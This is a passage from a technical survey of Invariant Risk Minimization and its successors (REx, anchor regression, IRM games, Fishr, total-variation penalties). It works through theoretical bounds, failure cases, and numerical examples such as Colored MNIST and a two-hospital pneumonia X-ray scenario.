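A linear representation $\Phi$ of rank $r$ keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. Suppose that one classifier $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every training environment, and let $v = \Phi^\top w$ be the resulting predictor. The normal equations then give

$$\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big]\,v - \mathbb{E}\big[X^eY^e\big]\Big) = 0 \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

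If we substitute $Y^e = v^{*\top}X^e + \epsilon^e$, the expression in brackets becomes $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e\epsilon^e]$. In every environment, this vector lies in the null space of $\Phi$, which has dimension $d-r$.

Environments are in linear general position if, for every nonzero $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\epsilon^e]$ span more than $d-r$ dimensions. In that case $v = v^*$, because if $v - v^*$ were nonzero, the vectors for the different environments wouldn't all fit into the $d-r$ dimensions. The predictor is therefore invariant across all environments, including those not seen in training.

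Each environment contributes one vector, so there must be more than $d-r$ environments. The condition has to hold for every $x$ at once, which adds another $d/r$:

$$|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}| \ge d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

With 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, this is $20 - 10 + 2 = 12$ environments. (The same paper defines general position with a strict inequality, which would make it 13.) The number rises to 19 with rank 5 and 39 with rank 1. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that almost any sufficiently large set of environments is in general position.

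The user doesn't choose $r$ directly, because the same predictor can come from representations of different ranks. The highest possible rank is $d$ minus the number of independent directions among the environments' risk gradients $\nabla R^e(v)$. With 12 environments, there can be up to 12 such directions, in which case the highest possible rank is only 8 and the guarantee requires 15 environments. At the invariant predictor, though, the gradients span at most as many directions as $Z_2$ has components. If $Z_2$ has 10, the highest possible rank is at least 10 and 12 environments are enough.

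### When spurious features outnumber the environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out what happens with fewer environments. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities everywhere. Given the label, there are $d_c$ invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features, their name for spurious ones:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I).$$

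The values of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are fixed, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between environments. The model receives an input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$ from which both sets of features can be recovered.

If $f$ and the representation are both linear, the optimal invariant predictor is the best solution to IRM's problem if and only if the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$, the number of environmental features. This holds under mild conditions that almost all sets of environments satisfy. With 10 invariant and 10 environmental features, IRM needs 11 environments, close to the 12 in the earlier calculation. The difference is larger for images, because the earlier bound grows with the number of inputs, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' count depends only on the number of environmental features. For photographs with 100,000 pixel values and a low-rank representation, the earlier bound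 would require about 100,000 environments or more.

With $d_e$ environments or fewer, IRM's best solution uses the environmental features. To see why, consider a single feature $t$ with mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$. The evidence it provides about the label, measured in log-odds, is $2mt/s^2$. Its best weight is therefore the same in every environment if the ratio $m/s^2$ is the same, even if $m$ and $s^2$ both change. So we look for a combination of environmental features, $p^\top z_e$ with $\lVert p\rVert = 1$, that satisfies

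$$p^\top \mu_e = \tilde\mu\,\sigma_e^2 \quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. This gives $E$ equations for the $d_e$ entries of $p$. If the means are linearly independent, a solution exists whenever $E \le d_e$. The combination then has mean $y\,\tilde\mu\,\sigma_e^2$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its best weight is $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. The representation $[z_c,\; p^\top z_e]$ satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk than $z_c$ alone because it contains more information about the label.

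For example, suppose a model has to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals. Cloudiness in the lungs is the invariant feature, with mean $+1$ for patients with the disease and $-1$ for the others. The type of scanner and a marking on the image are environmental features. In hospital A, the scanner feature has mean $+2$ or $-2$ depending on whether the patient has pneumonia, and the marking is uninformative. In hospital B, the marking has these means and the scanner feature is uninformative. All features have variance 1, and half the patients have pneumonia.

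Neither environmental feature is stable on its own, but their sum has mean $+2$ or $-2$ and variance 2 in both hospitals, so IRM keeps the sum. ERM trained on equal amounts of data from both hospitals gives the same predictor. The table shows the results for hospital C, where the scanner feature is reversed and the marking is again uninformative.

| Features used | Accuracy in A and B (%) | Accuracy in C (%) |
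|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Cloudiness and the sum (IRM and ERM) | 95.8 | 28.2 |
| The sum alone | 92.1 | 7.9 |

Adding a third training hospital where neither scanner nor marking is related to the disease would solve the problem. The sum would not help predict the disease there, so no single weight on it could be optimal in all three hospitals.

As the last row of the table shows, a predictor can satisfy the constraint and outperform the invariant predictor in training without using any invariant feature. In simulations where the environmental features had variance 1, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this remained possible until the number of environments reached roughly $d_e - d_c$. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that would be about 90 environments.

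They also trained IRM on data from their model, with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features alone allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, while the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label didn't change. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed badly when the researchers reversed the environmental features. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor. With exactly six, a few runs still found the invariant solution, perhaps because the better-scoring alternative is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. As on Colored MNIST, the results depended on careful tuning.

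Colour is the only spurious feature in Colored MNIST, which helps to explain why IRMv1 needs only two environments there and why Choe and colleagues found no benefit from adding more. A set of real photographs may contain hundreds of spurious features but come from only five or ten sources.

### A predictor that only looks invariant

When the representation can be any function, having more environments than environmental features no longer guarantees that IRM finds the invariant predictor. For any number of training environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on almost all the training data but behaves like ERM elsewhere.

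When $d_e$, the number of environmental features, is large and each has variance 1, the environmental features of nearly every example lie about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their mean for that environment and label. The construction places a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon d_e}$, with $\varepsilon$ slightly above 1, around each of these means. If an input's environmental features fall inside a ball, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Otherwise it outputs both kinds, and the classifier gives the environmental ones the weights that ERM would.

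The share of training data outside the balls is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min\{\varepsilon - 1,\, (\varepsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right).$$

With 1,000 environmental features and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the typical distance is 31.6 and the radius is 38.7. The share of images outside the radius is at most about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so even a billion training images would almost certainly include none of them. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so it is practically zero.

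In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every input falls outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. In this example, a distance of 50 between the means is enough, which is not much more than the expected distance of about 45 between two means drawn at random from a standard Gaussian. If the new environment reverses the environmental features strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

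Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the non-linear case, but their theorem proves only that a low IRMv1 loss doesn't guarantee an invariant predictor. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find the non-invariant predictor they construct. That predictor's only advantage in training is a lower risk on a tiny share of the data, and it changes its behaviour in a region with almost no training examples.

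Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where each one lies. They cite a related argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments overlap substantially.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 has another weakness, which more environments may not fix. In full IRM, the classifier on top of the representation can be any function. IRMv1 approximates a scalar version, in which the classifier can only multiply the model's output by a number. Every predictor that satisfies full IRM also satisfies the scalar version, but other predictors can satisfy it too.

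Kamath and colleagues show the effect on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. This time the shape bit is wrong only 10% of the time. The colour bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives each method's prediction when the shape bit is $+1$, and its loss (half the squared error).

| Method | Bits agree | Bits disagree | Loss, 20% environment | Loss, 25% environment | Test loss |
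|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scalar version depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. (Kamath and colleagues give ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictor they list for ERM has a loss of 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.) ERM and both versions of IRM follow shape when shape and colour disagree, so all three are right 90% of the time, even in the test. Their losses differ because colour changes how confident they are. Group DRO over pairs of label and colour would find the same predictor as full IRM here, by the same calculation as in the earlier two-bit problem.

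We can find the extra solution by writing the predictor as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Let $a = 0.8$ be the correlation between shape and label, and $b_e$ the correlation between colour and label in environment $e$. The scalar condition, $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f] = 0$, becomes

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for the other leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the shape-only predictor and the zero predictor. The other is

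$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}} = \pm 0.331.$$

With the positive sign, this is the scalar solution in the table. Neither weight depends on $b_e$, so the predictor satisfies the scalar condition at every colour error, and training environments with other colour errors can't rule it out. When the average colour error in training is below about 28%, it has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor, so the scalar version selects it over that predictor.

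Full IRM rejects this predictor because the same output corresponds to different expected labels in different environments:

| Colour error | Expected label when the output is 0.956 | Expected label when the output is 0.294 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| 25% | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.976 |

The model is overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they disagree. The two errors cancel within each environment, so multiplying all outputs by the same number can't improve the predictions, but a classifier that could adjust each output separately would.

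The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$, meaning shape is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is wrong 25% of the time, so the scalar version has no extra solutions and works as intended. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same failure when shape was wrong less than about 7.7% of the time.

Increasing the penalty weight from zero doesn't help, because the IRMv1 solution moves gradually from the ERM predictor to the scalar one and relies increasingly on colour.

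The failure was less clear in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these error rates, using squared error and 100 random combinations of settings. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. When they chose the settings by performance on the training environments, both methods had about the same test loss as a model that always predicts zero. The gap between the methods was clearer when the network processed colour and shape separately, and generally less clear with logistic loss.

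### Invariant features that stop being useful

Even full IRM can choose the wrong predictor if more than one feature is invariant. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, so both features are invariant. But $X_2$ is zero, and therefore uninformative, with probability $\tfrac13 + 2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between environments. The losses of the two predictors are

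$$R^e(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R^e(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e.$$

If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses $X_2$. As $\theta_e$ approaches its upper limit of $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss rises to 0.5, the same as a model that always predicts zero. A symptom in medical records could behave this way if it means the same thing in every hospital but some hospitals rarely record it.

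We would get $X_1$ if we required the joint distribution of the label and the representation, not just the relation between them, to be the same everywhere. This requirement is too strict for many problems, because no representation can satisfy it if the disease is more common in some hospitals than in others.

A feature that is invariant in training can also stop being invariant elsewhere. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a number between 0 and 1 determines the environment. When it is at most $\tfrac14$, shape is wrong 10% of the time and only the colour error rate varies. Above $\tfrac14$, the colour error rate stays at 30% and the shape error rate varies. This change can't be detected from training environments below $\tfrac14$, even with infinitely many of them.

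But if the probabilities of inputs and labels are analytic functions of that number, their values over any small range determine their values everywhere. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of inputs, almost any two environments are then enough for full IRM to identify every invariant predictor. Their proof for the scalar version requires infinitely many environments. Neither result helps IRM choose between two features that are both invariant, such as $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the earlier example.

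### Finite samples

With real data, an exact constraint is almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose that the shape bit is wrong 25% of the time in each of three environments, and the colour bit is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With unlimited data, both versions of IRM find the shape-based predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed these error rates slightly to imitate sampling error, so that shape was wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time, and colour 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. Errors of half a percentage point in the shape rate are typical of samples of about 7,500 examples. With the changed rates, the scalar version returned the zero predictor, because no other predictor satisfied the constraint exactly in all three environments.

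IRMv1 tolerates small violations because its penalty has a finite weight. At low weights, it gave similar results for the exact and altered error rates. As the weight increased, the solution for the altered rates suddenly became the zero predictor. With a larger sample, the weight could rise further before this happened.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues deal with this by allowing each environment to miss the scalar condition by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Kamath and colleagues credit them with proving bounds on how many examples the relaxed method needs for its OOD loss to come close to its value with unlimited data. The relaxation makes the scalar version usable with finite samples, but it doesn't remove the extra solutions. Kamath and colleagues suggest relaxing full IRM in a similar way, by accepting a classifier whose risk in each environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.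 They consider its implementation an open problem.

### A guarantee for non-linear models

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result without assuming linear models or Gaussian data. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and consider every environment in which $p(y \mid X_1)$ takes one fixed form. $X_2$ can have any relation to the label. The OOD risk of a predictor is its highest risk in any of these environments. They show that every solution to IRM's constrained problem also minimises the OOD risk if the following conditions hold:

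- The training environments rule out every representation that isn't invariant across all environments.
- Together, the training environments cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- For regression with squared error, the density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous. For classification with cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible for every value of $X_1$.

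The proof first shows that no predictor has a lower OOD risk than one that predicts the expected label given $X_1$ (or, for classification, the label probabilities given $X_1$). For any environment, there is another with the same $X_1$ and $Y$ but with random noise in place of $X_2$, so $X_2$ can't improve the predictions there.

The proof then shows that a representation invariant across all environments cannot depend on $X_2$. Suppose it gave different outputs for two values of $X_2$, with $X_1$ unchanged. We could construct one environment in which the first value always comes with a positive label and the second with a negative label, and another in which the pairing is reversed. The same output would correspond to a positive label in one environment and a negative label in the other, so the representation wouldn't be invariant. This argument works only if both labels are possible for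 the same $X_1$, which is why classification needs the condition on labels.

The theorem is consistent with the failures described earlier. In the hospital example, the sum of the scanner and marking features is invariant in both training hospitals but not in hospital C, so the training environments don't rule out every unstable representation. The predictor built from balls satisfies the constraint only approximately, but the theorem requires the constraint to hold exactly.

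The first condition is the most difficult to satisfy. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has found general requirements on the training environments that guarantee it in their setting. Their theorem also covers only exact solutions to the constrained problem over continuous functions. It uses a stricter definition of invariance, in which the whole distribution of the label must match across environments, not just its average. They leave open whether IRMv1 or any other practical method finds such solutions.

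### Which conditions can be checked

Users can test a trained model against the full IRM constraint, even if they trained it with IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues compared the average label at each model output across training environments on Colored MNIST, and users can repeat this comparison on held-out examples. In the counterexample with 10% shape error, about 2,000 examples per environment would usually be enough to distinguish the difference in average label at an output of 0.294 from chance.

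This test can't detect the problem in the hospital example, because there the predictor satisfies the constraint perfectly in both training hospitals. Testing on another hospital might reveal it, but that hospital's data could not then be used for training. For linear models, the user can also count the independent directions among the risk gradients and compare the result with the bound of Arjovsky and colleagues. Sampling noise adds small components in every direction, so the user must judge which ones to ignore.

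The number of spurious features is usually unknown, but a user can list the likely ones. If the list includes at least as many features as there are environments, the linear theory gives no reason to expect IRM to remove them all. A shorter list doesn't show that there are enough environments, since it may be incomplete.

Unlabelled data from deployment can help check whether the training data covers the inputs the model will see. If a classifier can easily distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs, the model may have to make predictions in regions where training did not test its invariance. The classifier may be relying on a harmless difference, such as image resolution, so it helps to repeat the test on the model's learned features.

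The user chooses the dimension of the representation, and repeated labels for the same example can show whether more than one label is plausible. But data from the training environments can't show whether the invariant relation will hold in new ones. Judging that takes subject knowledge, such as a radiologist's knowledge of whether a new type of scanner changes how pneumonia looks in an X-ray.

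## Methods that followed IRM, and methods between robustness and invariance

DRO over the training environments protects only against mixtures of those environments, while IRM aims to protect against any change in the spurious features. Risk extrapolation and anchor regression lie between the two, and each has a parameter that controls how far its protection extends beyond the training data. Most other successors to IRM keep its aim and try to fix one of its weaknesses, such as the difficult optimisation or a penalty that can be zero even when the model is not invariant.

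### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from DRO over environments and allow negative mixture weights. With $m$ environments and a minimum weight $q_{\min}$, the minimax form of risk extrapolation (REx) is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\substack{\sum_e q_e = 1 \\ q_e \ge q_{\min}}} \sum_{e} q_e R^e(\theta) = \min_\theta \Big[(1 - m\,q_{\min}) \max_e R^e(\theta) + q_{\min} \sum_e R^e(\theta)\Big].$$

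The worst case puts the minimum weight on every environment except the one with the highest risk. If two environments have risks of 0.2 and 0.3 and the minimum weight is −1, the weights are −1 and 2, and the objective is $-0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$. DRO, which has a minimum weight of 0, would give 0.3. The extra 0.1 is the difference between the risks, so training may increase the risk in the easier environment to bring the two risks closer together.

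Negative weights can correspond to real distributions outside the range of the training data. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. Weights of −1 and 2 give the risk in an environment where colour is wrong $2 \times 20\% - 10\% = 30\%$ of the time. The next table gives the solution for several minimum weights. The predictions are for a shape bit of $+1$, and the loss is half the squared error.

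| Minimum weight | Bits agree | Bits disagree | Risk, 10% environment | Risk, 20% environment | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DRO) | 0.846 | −0.143 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| −1 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.230 | 0.279 | 0.621 |
| −2 | 0.636 | 0.333 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.478 |
| −3 or lower | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With a minimum weight of −3, the extrapolated range reaches a colour error of 50%, where colour is uncorrelated with the label and the best predictor uses shape alone. That predictor has the same risk at every colour error, so lowering the minimum weight further doesn't change the best predictor. Some of the extrapolated distributions can't exist, since a minimum weight of −2 already allows a colour error of −10%.

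Krueger and colleagues found a second form simpler and more stable. V-REx adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_e R^e(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows the risks have to become equal. On the original Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept the published IRM settings and replaced only the penalty. Test accuracy was 68.7% for V-REx, 66.9% for IRM, 66.1% for the minimax form, 22.3% for DRO over the two environments and 17.1% for ERM. They note that some of these results involved tuning on the test set.

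V-REx should have a clearer advantage when the inputs also shift. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the same everywhere, a representation that keeps the whole input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM need not differ from ERM, but REx still evens out the risks. Krueger and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying how common the classes, digits or shades of colour were across the training environments. They tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never did better than chance. V-REx also failed in most trials, but it beat chance in 4.4% of them when the classes were imbalanced, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades of colour.

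Equal risks are the wrong goal when some environments are noisier than others. In the three-variable model, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the causal predictor has a risk of 5 in one training environment and 10 in the other because the noise in $Y$ differs. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $X_2$ alone, with a risk of 0.5 in both. With a large enough $\lambda$, V-REx therefore uses $X_2$ instead of $X_1$, and its predictor fails once someone intervenes on $X_2$. Krueger and colleagues also report poor results in their own linear tests when the noise varied between environments. Their proof that REx finds the causes of $Y$ in a linear model assumes equally noisy environments and requires three different interventions on every input.

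Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a test suite for domain generalisation, and chose its settings without using data from the test environment. They took the ERM and IRM results from DomainBed's creators. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy was 70.7% for ERM, 70.6% for V-REx and 70.2% for IRM. V-REx had a large lead over ERM on Colored MNIST, but it had none here, where other researchers had tuned the ERM baseline.

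### Anchor regression

In practice, shifts are seldom unlimited, and protection against unlimited shifts has a cost. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, let the user choose how large a shift to guard against. Their method needs an anchor $A$, a variable that nothing else in the model influences, such as the laboratory or period in which someone collected the data. For a linear model with error $r = Y - X^\top b$, it solves

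$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]^2\big].$$

If $A$ is the environment, the first term measures how much the errors vary within environments, and the second measures the average error in each one. With $\gamma = 1$, the two add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is the least-squares one. As $\gamma$ grows, the average error has to approach zero in every environment. The solution then approaches the causal coefficients if the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$ and varies enough to identify them.

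In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $H$ is a hidden variable, and

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because a high $X$ suggests a high $H$, which raises $Y$ further. In general the solution is $b = (4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. Now replace $A$ with a fixed shift $t$ in new data. The expected squared error is

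$$(1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

| Size of shift $t$ | Least squares ($b=1.67$) | Anchor, $\gamma=5$ ($b=1.29$) | Causal ($b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The causal predictor has the same error however far $X$ shifts, but it does not use the information $X$ carries about $H$. Up to a shift of 2, twice the size of the training shifts, it does no better than least squares. Full invariance therefore wastes predictive power by discarding a relation that would have held well enough for the shifts that occur.

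Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals the worst expected squared error over shifts that lie in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data and are up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large. In the example, $\gamma = 5$ protects against shifts of up to about 2.24. The theorem still holds if the anchor directly affects $Y$ or the hidden variables, although the method then no longer finds the causal coefficients. Those coefficients may not be what a user needs. In a second example, where the shift acted on the hidden variable, the causal predictor did worse than least squares at every size of shift.

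To run the method, we centre the data, multiply each environment's mean of $X$ and $Y$ by $\sqrt\gamma$, leave the deviations from the mean unchanged, and fit least squares to the result. For normally distributed data, setting $\gamma$ to 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error over values of the anchor. Otherwise the user has to choose $\gamma$ by judging how large future shifts will be.

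Anchor regression responds only to shifts in means. In the three-variable model, every variable has a mean of zero in both environments, so the second term is zero for any $b$ and the method returns the least-squares solution whatever $\gamma$ is. IRM can use those environments because the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ differs between them.

### An equilibrium in place of nested training

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, replace IRM's nested training problems with a game. Each environment has its own classifier $w^e$, and the model predicts with the average of the $m$ classifiers. Training updates them in turn, each time choosing the $w^e$ that gives the lowest risk in its own environment while the others stay fixed:

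$$w^e \in \arg\min_{w'} \; R^e\Big(\tfrac1m\big(w' + \textstyle\sum_{j\ne e} w^j\big)\circ\Phi\Big).$$

At a Nash equilibrium, changing one environment's classifier cannot lower the risk in that environment. Changing one classifier can move the average of the classifiers anywhere, so the average must be optimal in every environment, which is IRM's constraint. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues prove that the equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant predictors, including for nonlinear models.

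If the model's only input is the shape bit, the best average weight is 0.5 in both environments, so classifier weights of 1 and 0 are an equilibrium. If its only input is colour, the best average weight is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. When both weights start at zero and the classifiers update in turn, the first weight moves to 1.6, the second to −0.4, the first to 2.0, the second to −0.8, and they keep moving apart without end.

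We can stop this by limiting the weights, but the result may not be invariant. With a limit of 2, the updates end at 2 and −0.8. The average is 0.6, so the model still uses colour. If colour had the opposite relation to the label in the second environment, the classifiers would end at 2 and −2 and cancel out. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) proves convergence for linear regression, but only to approximate solutions.

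In their own experiments, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variation between runs. A simpler version omits the representation and trains only the classifiers. *FL Games* (2022), which adapts the method to data held by separate parties, describes this version as very effective too. But the equilibria are the same invariant predictors, so the game can't rule out a spurious combination that is stable in training, such as the sum of the scanner and marking features in the hospital example.

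### Invariant features that determine the label

IRM has a different problem when the invariant features predict the label perfectly. Suppose the shape bit always matches the label. Shape alone satisfies the constraint, but so do shape and colour together, because once the shape is known, colour doesn't change the expected label in any environment. The constraint therefore doesn't rule out using colour. This is the case in Colored MNIST without label errors, where IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM.

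*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) adds an information bottleneck to IRM, a constraint that favours representations carrying less information. In the two-bit problem, shape carries one bit. If colour is wrong 10% of the time, adding it raises the total to 1.47 bits without improving the predictions, so the bottleneck selects shape alone. The invariance constraint is still necessary in the original problem, where shape is wrong 25% of the time, because colour alone also carries one bit and predicts the training labels better than shape does.

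Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that the combination fixes key failures of this kind in linear classification and still succeeds where IRM did. They also prove that classification needs much stronger limits on the shift than linear regression does, and that without them OOD generalisation is impossible. The bottleneck doesn't help if a spurious feature matches the label perfectly in every training environment. It may even lead the model to use that feature instead of the invariant one, if the spurious feature is simpler.

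### Matching gradient variances

Fishr, the method from the 2022 paper by Ramé and colleagues, compares how widely gradients vary. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights. It then takes the variance $v_e$ of these gradients in each environment and penalises differences from the average variance $\bar v$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1m \sum_e R^e(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_e \lVert v_e - \bar v \rVert^2 .$$

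IRMv1 requires the average gradient to be zero, but large positive and negative gradients can cancel, leaving a zero average with a high variance. In the two-bit problem, suppose a predictor uses only colour and outputs 0.7 or −0.7. As in the EIIL example, each example's derivative is −0.21 when colour is right and 1.19 when it is wrong. Fishr penalises this predictor because the variance differs between environments, at 0.18 in the 10% environment and 0.31 in the 20% environment. The invariant predictor, which outputs 0.5 or −0.5, has a variance of 0.19 in both, so its penalty is zero.

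Fishr shares REx's weakness of penalising even a shape-based predictor if its error rate differs between environments. If shape is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other, the predictor's gradient variances are 0.16 and 0.21. Fishr also barely penalises a network that fits every training example almost perfectly, whichever features it uses, because all its gradients are close to zero and their variances nearly match.

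### Similar environments and memorisation

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, quantify this second problem for IRMv1, where it also occurs. If the risks in the training environments are non-negative and add up to at most $\delta$, and the derivative with respect to the scale $w$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$\big(\nabla_w R^e\big)^2 \le 2L\delta \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

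With $L = 1$ and a total risk of 0.001, each environment's penalty is at most 0.002. A large model can reach such a low risk using spurious features, particularly if the environments are similar.

To make the environments count as more varied, Yoshida and Slavakis apply REx to the penalty instead of the risk. REx relies on the fact that the risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the risks. IRMv1's penalty lacks this property because it squares an average. They therefore square each example's derivative first and average afterwards:

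$$J_e = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\nabla_w\, \ell(w\,\Phi(X), Y)\big)^2\Big].$$

The new penalty is the largest weighted sum of the $J_e$, where the weights can be negative, down to a chosen minimum. For the colour-based predictor above, $J_e$ is 0.18 in the 10% environment and 0.32 in the 20% environment. With a minimum weight of −1, the penalty is 0.46, which is the value of $J_e$ in an environment with a colour error of 30%. A second version adds the variance of the $J_e$ to their sum, as V-REx does with risks.

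IRMv1's penalty is zero for the invariant predictor, but $J_e$ is 0.19 because random label errors produce large derivatives for individual examples. Scaling down that predictor's outputs reduces $J_e$, which reaches zero when the model always outputs 0. A very large penalty weight would therefore shrink the predictions as well as discourage the use of colour.

Yoshida and Slavakis report that their method has better accuracy and calibration than existing IRM variants in their own tests on synthetic data and four image datasets. These results don't show whether the method is worth using in place of ERM, since they also point out that IRM variants often fail to beat a well-tuned ERM.

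### IRM as total variation

The total variation of a function measures how much it changes over its domain, by adding up the size of its gradient. Image-restoration methods minimise it to remove noise from pictures. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) applies the idea to the risk as a function of the classifier $w$. If changing the environment affects $w$ but not the features, IRMv1's penalty is a total-variation term with squared gradients.

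Image restoration often works better with absolute gradients, which preserve sharp edges. Lai and Wang make the same change to IRM:

$$\min_\Phi \; \mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w\circ\Phi)\big] + \lambda\, \Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|\,\big]\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose one model has gradients of 0.3 and 0.3 in two environments, and another has gradients of 0.6 and 0. The average squared gradient is 0.09 for the first model and 0.18 for the second, so IRMv1 penalises the second twice as much. The new penalty is 0.09 for both, because it treats one large gradient the same as several small ones with the same total.

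Lai and Wang also show that a fixed $\lambda$ isn't enough for OOD generalisation in general and that it should depend on the features. The objective that Wang, Lai and Zhong proposed in 2025 does this with a second neural network. It takes the model's parameters as input and outputs $\lambda$. The model trains to lower the total loss, while the second network trains to raise the penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \max_\Psi \; \mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w\circ\Phi)\big] + \lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\, \Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|\,\big]\Big)^2,$$

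where $\Psi$ stands for the second network's parameters. This is a primal-dual method: the model solves the primal problem and $\lambda$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the price of violating a constraint.

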